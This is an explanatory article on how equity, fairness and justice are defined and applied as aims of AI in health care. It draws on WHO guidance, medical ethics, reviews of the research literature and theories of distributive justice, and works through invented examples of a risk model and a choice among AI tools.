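# Equity, fairness and justice as aims of AI in health

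## What do equity, fairness and justice mean in health?

Equity, fairness and justice are ethical aims that governments, medical bodies and the World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations, set for health care and now also for artificial intelligence (AI) in health. AI here includes programs that read X-rays, chatbots that answer patients' questions and models that estimate who is likely to fall seriously ill. Hospitals use these risk estimates to decide who gets a scarce service first. Whether they share the service fairly depends on the definition of fairness, which doctors, economists and philosophers disagreed about long before such software existed.

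Equity, fairness and justice overlap in meaning. In *Medical ethics* (1994), the British doctor and philosopher Raanan Gillon notes that people often use justice and fairness as synonyms, and sums up the idea as a duty to adjudicate fairly between competing claims. This is a little circular, but it emphasises the competing claims. Public-health writers tend to say "equity" when discussing differences in health between groups. Computer scientists often use "fairness" more narrowly, to mean a formula that compares a model's predictions or errors between groups.

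### Inequality and inequity

A health inequality is any difference in health between people or groups. A health inequity is an unfair difference that somebody could avoid or remedy. Newborn girls weigh less on average than newborn boys, an inequality that hardly anyone would call unjust. If girls get fewer vaccinations than boys, that is an inequity. Both examples come from *Defining equity in health* (Braveman and Gruskin, 2003).

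Most cases are less obvious, and judging them unfair requires a separate argument. *Writing about health inequality* (Bergen, Kirkby and colleagues, 2025) gives a made-up example in which coverage of a health service is 20 percentage points higher among the richest people than among the poorest. The gap is a finding, but to call it an inequity, an author needs evidence of why it exists (in the example, richer people can afford more care) and the view that such a difference in access is unfair, which some readers may not share. A measured equality may also be inequitable, as when two groups see a doctor equally often but one is much sicker.

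WHO defines equity as "the absence of unfair, avoidable or remediable differences among groups of people", and its overview page, *Health equity*, adds a second standard, under which a society has health equity only once all its members can reach their full potential for health. A country in which every group fell equally far short of its potential would meet the first standard but not the second. WHO's Western Pacific page on health equity leaves "unfair" out of the definition, though it mentions fairness a few lines later. The word matters because some avoidable differences are not unfair. Skiers break more legs than people who stay at home, and they could avoid it, but nobody owes them a remedy on grounds of justice.

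The WHO wording draws on Margaret Whitehead's *The concepts and principles of equity and health*, a paper from the early 1990s on WHO's "Health for All" policy. Whitehead defined inequities as differences in health that are unnecessary and avoidable and also unfair and unjust. The paper aimed to start a debate among a wide public and did so, but it gave statisticians little they could calculate.

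Braveman and Gruskin wanted a measurable definition of equity in health. They defined it as the absence of systematic differences in health, and in the social conditions that most affect it, between groups with more and less wealth, power or prestige. They dropped avoidability as a criterion, partly because calling a difference unjust already implies that someone could have avoided it. They also worried that the inequities hardest to undo, because they are deeply rooted in a society's economy, would be judged the least inequitable. The criterion also doesn't specify who must be able to avoid the difference, whether the people affected, their government or other countries. Under their definition, an analyst doesn't need to know the exact cause of a gap, only that it follows social disadvantage systematically and that social conditions could plausibly contribute to it.

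This definition makes equity measurable. As the two researchers point out, people in power usually decide what counts as equitable, and in some countries they have defended women's worse conditions as suited to women's role. A measured gap between a group and the best-off group is harder to explain away. However, the definition covers only differences between groups at different levels of a social hierarchy. A wealthy patient with a rare, neglected disease may have a strong claim to help, but it is not a claim of equity in this sense.

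Braveman, with other colleagues, has also defined the aim in terms of opportunity, as everyone having "a fair and just opportunity to be as healthy as possible". *Evidence Clearinghouses as Tools to Advance Health Equity* describes this definition as widely used in public health, but researchers have not settled on a single one. *Terminology and Definitions of Racial Health Equity in Prominent Health Websites*, a systematic review, collected 69 definitions of equity, inequity and disparity. The most common theme, "unfair and avoidable differences", appeared in only 20 of them. *How equity in cancer services has been defined and measured*, a review of research on cancer care, found eight studies that explicitly defined equity. Access was the most frequent element in their definitions, and only one definition explicitly mentioned need. Shahrivari (2026), in *Can health justice be measured?*,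 argues that better data will not end this disagreement, because a gap in death rates, for example, is a matter of justice only under some theory of what is wrong with it, and there are competing theories.

### Equal treatment and treatment according to need

Suppose a hospital looks after 10,000 people with long-term illnesses and has money for six nurses to phone and visit patients between appointments. The nurses have 9,600 working hours a year between them. Split equally, that gives each patient just under an hour, which is close to useless. If the hospital picks 300 patients, each gets 32 hours. Almost everyone would choose to pick, and would say the hours should go to the patients who need them most.

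The oldest principle relevant to fairness in health is Aristotle's, that like cases should be treated alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) states it mathematically. If two people have some relevant quality in the amounts X and Y, their shares X′ and Y′ are just when X/Y = X′/Y′. For example, if the relevant quality is need, and one patient needs twice as much nursing as another, the just shares of 12 hours are 8 and 4. An equal split would be just only if their needs were equal. Gillon explains that health economists use "horizontal equity" for the equal treatment of equals and "vertical equity" for the unequal treatment of unequals in proportion to the relevant difference.

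The formula does not specify which quality to put into it. In the passage of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that Richard Lee reproduces in *Aristotle on Distributive Justice*, Aristotle says that all men agree that shares should follow merit "in some sense", but that democrats take merit to be free status, oligarchs wealth or noble birth, and aristocrats excellence. All three groups can accept the formula. Johnson and Jordan (2025) report in *Should Like Cases Be Decided Alike?* that critics have therefore called the maxim vacuous or, worse, a tool of oppression.

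"Vacuous" seems slightly too harsh. Many philosophers add a presumption of equality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a burden of proof: whoever wants unequal shares has to justify them impartially. This rules out giving the 300 places to friends of the hospital's directors, but it still allows many other schemes.

In health care, the usual candidate for the missing quality is need. *An intersectionality framework for identifying relevant covariates in health equity research* cites Meghani and Gallagher's argument that equal services for groups with unequal needs produce inequity. But the equation works only for things that come in amounts, and need has no agreed unit. The neediest patient could be the sickest one, the one a nurse could help most, or the one with nobody at home, and each definition would give a different list of 300 names. Meeting need is also only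 one defensible aim. Gillon lists others, including equal access, the greatest total benefit from the money, patients' freedom to choose and limits on what taxpayers have to pay, and observes that no health service can fully meet all of them at once.

### How justice entered medical ethics

Modern medical ethics first took up these questions in research. In 1974 a US law created a national commission to identify ethical principles for studies on human beings, and its Belmont Report (1979) settled on respect for persons, beneficence (securing people's well-being and not harming them) and justice. The commission understood justice as a question of who receives the benefits of research and who bears its burdens. It had in mind the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when poor patients on public wards served as research subjects while the improved care went mainly to private patients. It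 also had in mind the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which researchers observed the untreated disease in disadvantaged rural Black men and kept effective treatment from them long after it was generally available.

The commission listed five accepted rules for sharing things out: equally, or according to need, effort, contribution to society, or merit. It did not choose among them. It also noted that even if every researcher selects subjects fairly, the overall pattern can be unjust, because a society's prejudices are built into its institutions. The same point applies directly to software that learns from hospital records.

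In the same year, the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. According to McCormick, in *Principles of Bioethics*, the book made principles the popular way to approach problems in clinical medicine. It resembles the Belmont Report because Beauchamp had co-written that report as a staff philosopher, as *Principled effects* notes. The book's four principles are respect for autonomy (a patient's right to decide), beneficence, non-maleficence (not doing harm) and justice. Each is binding unless it conflicts with another, in which case someone has to weigh them, because none automatically outranks the rest. The philosopher Bernard Gert and colleagues objected that most of the principles merely remind people what to think about, which is a fair description of the justice principle in particular. Many later statements on AI in health nonetheless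 use this vocabulary of principles.

Justice in health can be distributive, procedural or relational, and the nursing scheme raises questions of all three kinds. Distributive justice is fairness in who receives benefits and who bears burdens, so here it concerns who gets the 300 places. Procedural justice is fairness in how people reach a decision, whatever its result. *Social justice for adults with high body weight* (Weidinger, Renelt and Hansen, 2026) explains that Beauchamp and Childress turn to procedures such as waiting lists or lotteries when the distributive rules conflict or give no answer. Relational justice means that people stand as equals, free from domination, disrespect and exclusion. The philosopher Nancy Fraser, whom the paper also discusses, takes a similar approach by including recognition and representation in justice alongside redistribution. A hospital could give a minority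 group its exact share of nursing places and still wrong its members if the nurses talk down to them or nobody from that community had a say in the scheme.

### From data to a decision

The hospital can't interview 10,000 patients every month, so it buys or builds a prediction model to pick the 300. At each step between the old records and the nurse's first phone call, someone makes a choice that changes who benefits. The first choice comes before there is any data, when managers decide that the problem is a shortage of nursing support rather than, say, transport to the clinic.

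Then analysts assemble the training data, the records of past patients from which the model will learn. These include ages, diagnoses, test results, prescriptions and visits. The analysts choose whose records to include and which categories to use. People who rarely reached a doctor have sparse records or none. Arias-Duart, Cardello and Cortés (2025), in *Bias by Design?*, looked for such problems in a Spanish project on diseases of ageing. One of the project's studies used data from a private hospital, so its patients were mainly wealthier. In another, on hearing loss, the standard list of occupations had no entry for homemakers. When the team added one, it applied to 35% of the women and none of the men.

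Next the developers choose the target, or label, the recorded outcome they train the model to predict. Hospital records don't show who would benefit from a nurse, so the developers have to use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. They might use an emergency admission within twelve months, the cost of the patient's care, or the number of illnesses that got worse, and each choice puts different people near the top of the list.

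Developers then train the model by finding the combination of recorded facts that best predicted the target among past patients, whose outcomes the hospital already knows. For a new patient, the model turns the same facts into a score. If the model is accurate, a score of 0.34 means that about 34 in 100 such patients will have an emergency admission within the year. At this stage the developers decide which facts the model may use and which patients to check its accuracy on, and good average accuracy can hide poor accuracy for a small group.

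To use the score, someone must set a threshold above which the hospital offers a patient a place. If 300 patients score above 0.30 and 800 score above 0.20, each patient might get 32 hours of nursing with the higher threshold and 12 with the lower one. Data alone cannot determine which threshold is better, because that depends on how much worse it is to miss a patient who needed help than to give each patient less of it. Managers often let the budget determine the threshold, which is also a choice about who goes without help.

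In the last step, a nurse telephones patients during working hours, perhaps in only one language, and after a few failed attempts offers the place to the next person on the list. Patients who work shifts or share a phone drop out, however well the model ranked them. Patients at high risk also do not necessarily benefit much from the visits, because some of them will end up in hospital whatever the nurse does. If the visits work, the patients who received them have fewer admissions, and a later model trained on the new records may rate similar people as low-risk, so that they no longer get visits.

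### Two meanings of bias

Writers on health AI call many of these problems "bias", a word with two meanings. In statistics, bias is systematic error, which makes estimates miss the truth in a consistent direction, whereas random errors tend to cancel out. In ordinary moral speech, it is unjust disadvantage or favouritism. Arias-Duart and colleagues collect definitions of both sorts, from systematic errors that leave a distance between prediction and truth to "systematic and unfair favoritism", and hold that all of them imply a moral judgement. The statistical definitions do not, because anyone with the data can check the distance between a prediction and a recorded outcome without an opinion on justice. One of their examples of "age bias" is a Parkinson's study in which most participants were between 60 and 79, which they add fits what doctors know of the disease. Such a sample might well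 lead a model to mistake signs of age for signs of illness, but using a mostly elderly sample to study a disease of old age does not by itself wrong anybody.

Either kind of bias can occur without the other. Suppose the nursing model overstates every patient's risk by exactly five percentage points. If the hospital fills its 300 places from the top of the list, this systematic error does not change who gets them, and no one is worse off. Now suppose two women have equally severe heart failure. One lives near the hospital and goes in whenever her breathing gets worse. The other lives two hours away, has no car and stays at home. A model that predicts emergency admission scores them at 0.34 and 0.24. If 24 in 100 patients like the second woman do have an emergency admission, her score contains no systematic error. Yet she falls below the threshold of 0.30 despite being as ill as the first woman,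 and more records of the same kind would only make the estimate of her admission risk more precise.

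## What do the ethics principles for health AI ask for?

When WHO asked a group of 21 outside experts to write ethical principles for AI in health, nobody had yet proposed a set for adoption worldwide. The group's guidance came out in 2021. ITU's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2022) is an edition of it from the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The guidance has six principles:

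- protect human autonomy, so that people keep control of medical decisions
- promote human well-being, safety and the public interest
- make AI transparent and explainable, so that developers, users and regulators can understand it
- make clear who is responsible for a system and who answers for the harm it does
- ensure inclusiveness and equity
- promote AI that is responsive and sustainable, meaning that institutions keep checking whether it works where they use it and can keep it running

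The experts grounded these in four basic moral requirements, which they took to be uncontroversial and which match Beauchamp and Childress's four principles. Justice or fairness requires treating everyone fairly, which includes ensuring that no person or group suffers "discrimination, neglect, manipulation, domination or abuse". Hardly anyone would defend those five things, so the requirement probably is uncontroversial. But it doesn't address need or how to rank competing claims, so a hospital choosing 300 patients out of 10,000 would learn from it only what to avoid.

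Building AI principles on medical ethics was already common. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) compared the four principles of bioethics with 47 principles from six earlier statements on AI in general. It found a good fit and proposed adding explicability, which combines understanding how a system works with knowing who answers for it. A year later, *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, reviewed 84 sets of guidelines and found "justice and fairness" in 68 of them. It grouped equity, equality, inclusion, diversity, non-discrimination, access and redress under that theme. This was a reasonable way to survey vocabulary, but it shows only that most of the guidelines agree some word of this kind belongs on the list. Vayena also worked on the 2018 comparison and co-chaired WHO's expert group, so it is not surprising that the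 lists look alike.

Most guidelines on health AI don't explain where their principles come from. Arbelaez Ossa, Milford and colleagues (2024), in *AI Through Ethical Lenses*, screened 179 documents, kept eight that gave ethical guidance on AI in health care, and read them closely for their assumptions. Only WHO had set out a theoretical basis, in bioethics and human rights, and two British documents borrowed it by cross-reference. The other guidelines left readers to work out what the principles meant. Several also left out who should act on the principles. For example, the United Arab Emirates' policy calls for verifiable and explainable AI but doesn't name anyone responsible for ensuring it.

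### The fifth principle, clause by clause

WHO's guidance has seven paragraphs on the principle "Ensure inclusiveness and equity", which contain about eight separate demands. They explain what inclusiveness requires but do not define equity.

WHO first asks designers to encourage the widest possible "appropriate, equitable use and access", whatever a person's age, gender, income or ability. The word "appropriate" limits this considerably. Elsewhere in the guidance, WHO warns against bringing cheap AI diagnosis to places where many people would be correctly diagnosed with a disease but find no treatment for it.

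WHO also asks companies, regulators and health systems to hire people from diverse backgrounds, cultures and disciplines. The people who will have to use a system or will be affected by it should take an active part in designing and evaluating it, and they should be sufficiently diverse. WHO does not specify how diverse is sufficient, or how much influence participants should have over the result. It suggests that open-source software can improve participation, though this surely helps programmers more than patients.

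The fourth demand is that the technology should suit low- and middle-income countries (LMICs) as well as rich ones. It should be adaptable to the devices and networks people have there. Developers should also allow for differences in language, ability and forms of communication around the world, and should not widen the "digital divide", the gap in access to digital technology.

WHO describes bias as a threat to equity because it is "a departure, often arbitrary, from equal treatment". Its example is a program that learns to diagnose skin cancer from pictures of one skin colour and is less accurate on another. The description fits this example well but fits health care in general less well, because treating people according to need is also a departure from equal treatment, and a desirable one. The word "often" presumably allows for departures that are not arbitrary, but WHO gives no test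 for telling which departures are arbitrary.

The principles also ask that training data be accurate, complete, diverse and free of sampling bias. If a minority is under-represented, developers may need to oversample it, making its share of the data larger than its share of the population, so that the program works as well for its members as for everyone else.

The seventh and most political demand is that AI should minimise the "inevitable power disparities" between health-care providers and patients, and between the companies that make AI and the people who rely on it. Public agencies should control the data that private health-care providers collect. Everyone should benefit from the technology, not only those who sell it, and patients should get help understanding their health and talking to those who treat them.

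Finally, somebody must monitor the effects, including any that fall disproportionately on particular groups, and people who suffer discrimination must have redress. WHO sets out the forms of redress under its fourth principle, including compensation, sanctions and a guarantee that the harm will not happen again. Under its third principle, it asks for tests broad enough to reveal differences in accuracy by race, ethnicity, gender and age.

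These demands draw on all three kinds of justice. Access concerns distributive justice, participation concerns procedural justice, and the paragraph on power largely concerns relational justice. An institution can therefore meet several of the demands and still fail patients on another. Suppose the hospital with the nursing scheme hires a diverse team, consults its patients and trains its model on complete and representative records. If the model still predicts emergency admission, the woman with heart failure who lives two hours away still falls below the threshold. Monitoring might reveal this, but only if someone compares patients by their distance from the hospital. WHO does not list distance among the characteristics it names, although "other relevant human characteristics" could perhaps be stretched to cover it.

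### Where the demands conflict

WHO asks for data without sampling bias and, in the next sentence, allows oversampling. Oversampling deliberately gives some groups extra weight, which is a sampling bias in the statistical sense. Handling every patient's record the same way would mean sampling each group in proportion to its size. WHO's two statements are consistent only if equal treatment means equally good results for each group, rather than the same handling of each record.

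Making a program work more equally well across groups can increase the total number of cases it misses. In an invented example, a developer can afford 10,000 training images, and 5% of patients with skin cancer have dark skin. With 9,500 images of light skin and 500 of dark skin, the program misses 5% of cancers on light skin and 20% on dark skin. With 8,000 and 2,000 images, it misses 5.5% and 12%. The second version is much closer to equal quality, but among 100,000 patients with cancer it misses 5,825 cases, compared with 5,750 for the first, because it misses 475 more light-skinned patients and only 400 fewer dark-skinned ones. If the developer can find money for an extra 1,500 images of dark skin, the conflict mostly goes away. If not, the fifth principle favours the second version but sets no limit on how many additional missed cancers are acceptable.

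Access and absence of bias can also conflict. In a clinic without a dermatologist, nurses working alone might spot 60% of skin cancers in every group, and with a program's help 90% on light skin and 70% on dark skin. Every group would be better off, but the clinic would have a new 20-point disparity. WHO wants the widest appropriate access, and it also says developers have a duty to avoid introducing disparities. It accepts that a tool which isn't worth its risks in a rich country may be worth them in a poor one, where the alternative could be a wrong diagnosis or none. That seems to favour using the program in this clinic. Critics could reply that the same reasoning gives companies a reason to sell poorer countries a worse product.

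Monitoring can conflict with WHO's first principle, autonomy, which includes privacy. Checking whether a program fails patients of one ethnicity or income level more often requires recording ethnicity or income, which some patients would rather keep private.

WHO's experts knew that their principles would conflict, so they recommend that decision-makers weigh all the relevant considerations through a process that the people concerned regard as fair and legitimate. Like Beauchamp and Childress, they rely on procedure to resolve these conflicts. This is sensible, but two hospitals could follow the recommendation conscientiously and adopt opposite policies on the same program.

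### What WHO has added since 2021

In January 2024 WHO published separate guidance on large multi-modal models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can take in text, images and other data. WHO's *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026) summarises the risks identified in that guidance, two of which concern equity. The first is that most of the medical research these models learn from comes from rich countries, so their answers are likely to reflect those countries' perspective. The second is that most of the models operated only in English. The leading models now answer in dozens of languages, but the concern remains that a model works best in languages with plenty of training text.

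The 2026 document, published in July, covers the ethical review of studies that use AI to analyse health data and studies of AI tools themselves. Its standard of fairness, a fair share of burdens and benefits for every group, is much the same as the Belmont Report's. With AI, the burdens also fall on people whom older research ethics rarely considered, including the workers, often in LMICs, who label training data or filter violent material out of it. According to WHO, intermediary companies often pay these workers less than the local minimum wage, and those who do the filtering can suffer psychological distress without access to counselling.

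WHO's guidance on biased data is also less strict than its fifth principle might suggest. Researchers should find out what biases a data set has. They can then add other data, test for bias, publish the results with a statement of their limits, or even label the product as potentially harmful to the people whom the data left out. But they need not abandon a study just because its results will apply only to some groups, since researchers cannot overcome every inequity in a society. For example, mobile phone data used to track people's movements tend to over-represent men, city-dwellers and the relatively wealthy. A study using such data may still be worth doing during an epidemic, and the ethics committee has to judge whether the benefit justifies the under-representation of other groups.

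People in North America, Europe and East Asia fund, design and lead most AI research, and collections of genetic data consist largely of samples from white Europeans. In the chapter on low- and middle-income countries (LMICs), WHO warns that researchers who collect data elsewhere to correct this imbalance may use inclusion to justify practices that would otherwise be forbidden. It discusses two such practices. "Health data colonialism" means acquiring data from LMICs without proper regard for consent, privacy or the interests of the community that the data come from. "Ethics dumping" means carrying out research in a country with weak ethical oversight because the researchers' own country would not permit it.

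WHO therefore considers it inadequate merely to include data sets from LMICs. It wants local researchers to help create the data and design the studies, and to share the credit. Its ethics committee has sometimes given in-country teams exclusive use of locally collected data for a limited period. This shifts some power to those teams but, as WHO acknowledges, delays what others could learn from the data. Where developers do not test a technology in LMICs at all, WHO mainly wants to ensure that nobody introduces it to populations on which it was not tested. This is the safe course, but countries where nobody tests the technology then go without it.

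### How other codes compare

The National Academy of Medicine, which advises the United States on health, sets out six commitments in *An Artificial Intelligence Code of Conduct for Health and Medicine* (2025): advance humanity, ensure equity, engage impacted individuals, improve workforce well-being, monitor performance, and innovate and learn. The code makes participation and monitoring separate commitments, whereas WHO includes them in its principle on equity. That leaves two priority actions under the equity commitment.

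One of the Academy's proposals is to develop standard metrics for bias in data, in a model's output and in its use. A hospital could check whether a group is missing from the training records, whether the model makes more errors about its members, and whether doctors follow the model's advice less often for patients in that group. A model might pass any one of these checks and fail the others. The metrics are meant to achieve an "equitable distribution of benefit and risk", but the Academy does not choose a formula or say what distribution would count as equitable. It assigns that work to researchers and federal agencies.

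The other action is to give incentives and support to organisations and communities with few resources, so that they can benefit from AI. Responsibility for this falls on federal agencies, including the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, and the National Institutes of Health, which fund research. The Academy also suggests that insurers and health systems could raise or lower payments to reward equitable and effective AI. This support addresses a problem that a statistical test would not detect, because a rural clinic that cannot afford a program is not counted in the program's error rates.

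In its chapter on putting the code into practice, the National Academy of Medicine gives developers the difficult job of translating "societal and cultural concepts of equity" into software. It concedes that they may have no formal training in ethics and mostly cannot represent patients' interests, so it recommends that patients, users and experts in ethics and equity guide them. It also asks ethicists and equity experts to weigh conflicts between different groups' priorities, guided by "the greatest good" for the health of the individual and the community. This is a strange instruction to give an expert on equity, because in the skin-cancer example the version that does the most good in total also has the larger gap between groups.

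Three international bodies have written principles for AI in all fields. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted the first intergovernmental standard in May 2019, and the G20 governments based their own principles on it a month later. The European Commission appointed a group of 52 people from universities, civil society and industry, which published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in 2019. The members of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021. The European group is unusually explicit that fairness has both a substantive side, which is a just distribution of benefits and burdens and freedom from unfair bias, and a procedural side, which is the ability to contest a decision and get redress. None of these documents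 is legally binding, and neither are WHO's guidance or the American code.

| Document | Wording | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| WHO guidance, 2021, in the ITU edition | Inclusiveness and equity | Wide access, diverse staff, participation, unbiased data, smaller power disparities, monitoring and redress |
| WHO guidance on large multi-modal models, 2024 | High-income country bias | Attention to whose research and languages the models learn from |
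| WHO, 2026 | Fair selection; fairness and inclusivity | Fair shares of burdens and benefits, equal research partnerships, no exploitation in the name of inclusion |
| National Academy of Medicine, 2025 | Ensure equity | Standard bias metrics, support for organisations with few resources |
| OECD, 2019 | Human-centred values and fairness | Respect for equality, diversity and social justice, among other values |
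| European Commission's expert group, 2019 | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | No unfair bias, accessible design, participation |
| UNESCO, 2021 | Fairness and non-discrimination | Social justice, benefits of AI accessible to all |

The most common requirement is to avoid bias or discrimination. The most demanding requirements, such as paying for access in poor places or giving up control over data, appear in fewer documents and are usually vaguer. None of the documents contains a rule for choosing between two patients who both need a service when only one can receive it. WHO's 2021 guidance discusses using AI for rationing, but outside its statement of principles.

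### How researchers use the words

Two reviews have examined how much the research literature discusses these ideas. For *Responsible artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Ihaddouchen, Buijsman and colleagues (2025) searched four databases and Google Scholar for papers on AI in hospitals up to December 2023. They found 4,770 records and kept 673 papers that mentioned at least one of WHO's six principles or an equivalent. Two reviewers looked for keywords linked to each principle, checked that the keywords were used in an ethical context, and judged whether the paper discussed the principle in depth or only briefly.

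Equity was the principle most often treated in depth, in 333 papers (49%), followed by transparency (45%) and autonomy (42%). Only 6% treated sustainability in depth. The team had already selected these papers for discussing ethics, so the 49% does not show that half of all research on hospital AI deals with equity. The team's standard for "in depth" was also fairly generous. In its own example, a study counted as treating the whole fifth principle in depth because it described a way of reducing bias while building a model, though such a study need not have considered access, languages or power.

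Of the 44 papers that developed a specific clinical application, 16 (36%) treated equity in depth. None of the applications had got further than a real-time test outside the normal clinical workflow. WHO's guidance had little visible effect on what researchers discussed. Papers from before and after its publication in 2021 covered an average of 2.0 principles in depth, and the mix of principles barely changed. One of the review's co-authors led the development of the guidance at WHO and another sat on the expert group, so the team had no obvious motive to play down its influence.

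The second review, *Recommended guidelines concerning artificial intelligence and health equity* (Efird, Park and colleagues, 2026), searched four databases in January 2025 for commentaries, opinion pieces and literature reviews on AI and health equity. It screened 860 abstracts and included 166 articles, of which 106 were commentaries, editorials or opinion pieces. Only 22 of the 166 (13%) defined health equity, most often along the lines of WHO's general definition. More than twice as many (48) offered a figure, chart or framework to help others use AI equitably.

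Defining equity matters less when an article addresses a specific problem. Showing that a program misses more cancers on dark skin, for example, identifies a problem under almost any definition. But 113 of these articles (68%) did not focus on any particular disease or health outcome, and general recommendations depend more on the definition. A typical one is to "make equity central at every stage", which a developer cannot act on until someone has settled what equity is. Efird and colleagues fear that if the aim stays vague, resources will go mainly to the groups that are already best off. Their review cannot test this, because it covers what scholars recommend and not what happened to patients. Two-thirds of the 22 articles with a definition have appeared since 2023, which may be a sign of improvement, although the number of articles on the subject was also growing quickly.

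Most of this writing comes from rich countries. In the hospital review, 83% of first authors worked in high-income countries and none in a low-income one, and four of the 673 papers came from Africa. In the review of health equity, 116 of the 166 first authors (70%) were in the United States, and only four articles focused on low- and middle-income countries (LMICs), including one on India and one on Thailand. Both teams searched mainly international databases, and Ihaddouchen and colleagues accepted only papers in English, so they will have missed some local work. WHO's 2021 expert group was more mixed, with eight of its 21 members based in LMICs, including Uganda, Tunisia, India and South Africa.

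## Which theories of justice stand behind the principles, and where do they disagree?

WHO's experts based their principles on bioethics and human rights and did not adopt a theory of justice. Several theories could support the principles, and they lead to different decisions even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose a country has two equal-sized groups. People in the better-off group can expect 70 healthy years and people in the worse-off group 60, and the health ministry can pay for only one of three AI tools.

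| Option | Better-off group | Worse-off group | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 70 | 60 | 65 | 10 |
| Tool 1 | 76 | 61 | 68.5 | 15 |
| Tool 2 | 71 | 64 | 67.5 | 7 |
| Tool 3 | 63 | 63 | 63 | 0 |

Tool 1 might read heart scans, which are done mostly on people in the better-off group. Tool 2 might help nurses in clinics that mainly serve the worse-off group. Tool 3 might be a staffing program that moves specialists from well-equipped hospitals to poorly equipped ones, so that the better-off group loses seven years and the worse-off group gains only three.

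### Totals, equality and priority

Utilitarians would choose tool 1. Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, explains that only the size of the benefits matters to them. In practice they often favour the poor, because an extra $100 does more for someone who has little. That reason doesn't apply here, because the table already counts the benefits themselves and a healthy year is worth the same to anyone. The utilitarian view fits WHO's principle on well-being and the public interest and the National Academy of Medicine's instruction to pursue "the greatest good". Shahrivari traces cost-effectiveness measures, including the quality-adjusted life year (a year of life weighted by how healthy it is), to this view.

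People who think inequality is bad in itself, and care about nothing else, would choose tool 3, even though it leaves the country with less health than no tool at all. Compared with tool 2, the better-off group loses eight years and the worse-off group loses one. The levelling down objection to strict equality is that it is hard to see what is good about an equality that leaves both groups worse off. One answer is that inequality harms the people who have less, so ending it does them some good. Parfit (2012) rejects this answer in *Another Defence of the Priority View*. He argues that before anyone had crossed the Atlantic, it was not bad for Europeans if people in America, unknown to them, were better off.

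Egalitarians usually care about the total as well. They can reject tool 3 and still count the 15-year gap under tool 1 as a drawback. But as Parfit points out, they have no principled way to weigh equality against the total and can only say that a particular decision seems right. Temkin (2003) nonetheless defends equality in *Equality, priority or what?* and denies that priority for the worse off can replace it. WHO comes closest to demanding strict equality when it treats bias as a departure from equal treatment.

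Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but they do not object to the gap itself. Switching from tool 1 to tool 2 takes five years from each person in the better-off group and gives three years to each person in the worse-off group. If a year for the worse-off group has weight w and a year for the better-off group has weight 1, tool 2 is better when 3w > 5, or w > 5/3. At a weight of 1.5, prioritarians would agree with the utilitarians that tool 1 is better. They would not prefer tool 3 to tool 2 at any weight, but they would prefer tool 3 to no tool if w were above 7/3.

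Prioritarians have no agreed value for w. Their theory also applies to individuals, and group averages can hide a very sick person in the better-off group. Still, it suits medicine better than egalitarianism in at least one respect. *The Ethical Basis of Severity as a Priority Setting Criterion in Healthcare* (2025) argues that if the severity of an illness depended on comparison with other people, a patient could become a more severe case merely because everyone else got healthier. Prioritarians have good reason to support oversampling under-represented patients and paying for AI in clinics with few resources.

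John Rawls's difference principle, from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), is more extreme. It permits inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off group. It therefore leads to tool 2, because 64 years is the most the worse-off group can get. This would be true even if tool 1 gave the other group 90. But Rawls designed the principle for a society's main institutions and for goods such as income, so using it to share out years of health goes beyond its original purpose.

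### Opportunity, capability and having enough

Rawls also required fair equality of opportunity, and the philosopher Norman Daniels extended this to health. Disease and disability close off opportunities. As *Health care as a universal right* summarises the argument, a society that owes its members fair opportunity should therefore treat these losses as unfair and not just as bad luck. This is probably the most direct support for WHO's demand for the widest equitable access. To apply it, the ministry would need to know when in life people lose their healthy years, because ten years of illness in youth close off more careers than ten years after retirement. Fair opportunity also does not determine whom to treat first when there is too little care for everyone. For that, Daniels turned to a fair procedure he called accountability for reasonableness.

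The economist Amartya Sen's capability approach judges a society by what people are actually able to do and be. Someone who fasts and someone who starves may be equally undernourished, but only the first could have eaten. Jennifer Prah Ruger has applied the approach to health, arguing that everyone should be able to avoid early death and preventable illness. Equal resources do not guarantee equal capability, since an app that explains symptoms in English does little for a patient who reads only Tamil. This gives WHO a good reason to demand that developers allow for differences in language, ability and devices. WHO's definition of health equity, which refers to everyone's full potential, is also close to Sen's view. But the approach mainly identifies what to distribute. A ministry that adopts it could still aim to make capabilities equal, to favour people who have the least, or to bring everyone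 up to a minimum.

Sufficientarians judge the tools by whether everyone reaches a minimum. If the minimum is 62 healthy years, tool 1 fails because it leaves half the population at 61. Tools 2 and 3 both pass, and tool 2 gives everyone more than tool 3 does. The result depends heavily on where the minimum is set. If it is 61, tool 1 also passes, and a sufficientarian who counts benefits above the minimum equally would choose it. If it is 70, every option leaves at least half the population below it.

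The best-known threshold for "enough" in health care is the bioethicist John Harris's "fair innings", which holds that resources should go towards giving everyone a reasonable length of life. Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, describes it as the first sufficientarian approach to distributive justice. Harris originally set the threshold at around 70 years, and Savulescu suggests that it might now be 80. It is sensible to adjust the threshold to what medicine can achieve, but this means that "enough" is partly a comparison with what other people have.

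A threshold is attractive because it limits concern for the worse off to people below it. Crisp (2003), in *Equality, priority, and compassion*, objects that priority for the worse off gives odd results among people who are all doing well. Health officials may not need to settle the question, because either theory could justify targeting, which means directing services to particular groups. *How do high-level African directors of policy and planning operationalize health equity?* (2025) found that targeting was the directors' main approach.

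### Facts that the table lacks

For luck egalitarians, the most important fact is why one group has ten fewer healthy years, and the table does not show it. Arneson (1999) describes their ideal society as one in which people's prospects differ only because of voluntary choices or faulty conduct. Luck egalitarians distinguish option luck, which follows from choices people knowingly made, from brute luck, which people could neither choose nor reasonably foresee. Members of the worse-off group have a claim to help if the cause is living beside a smelter, but may have none if they knowingly took up a dangerous sport. Most real causes are harder to classify. Smoking, for example, is a choice, but people often start in their teens, and more often where everyone around them smokes.

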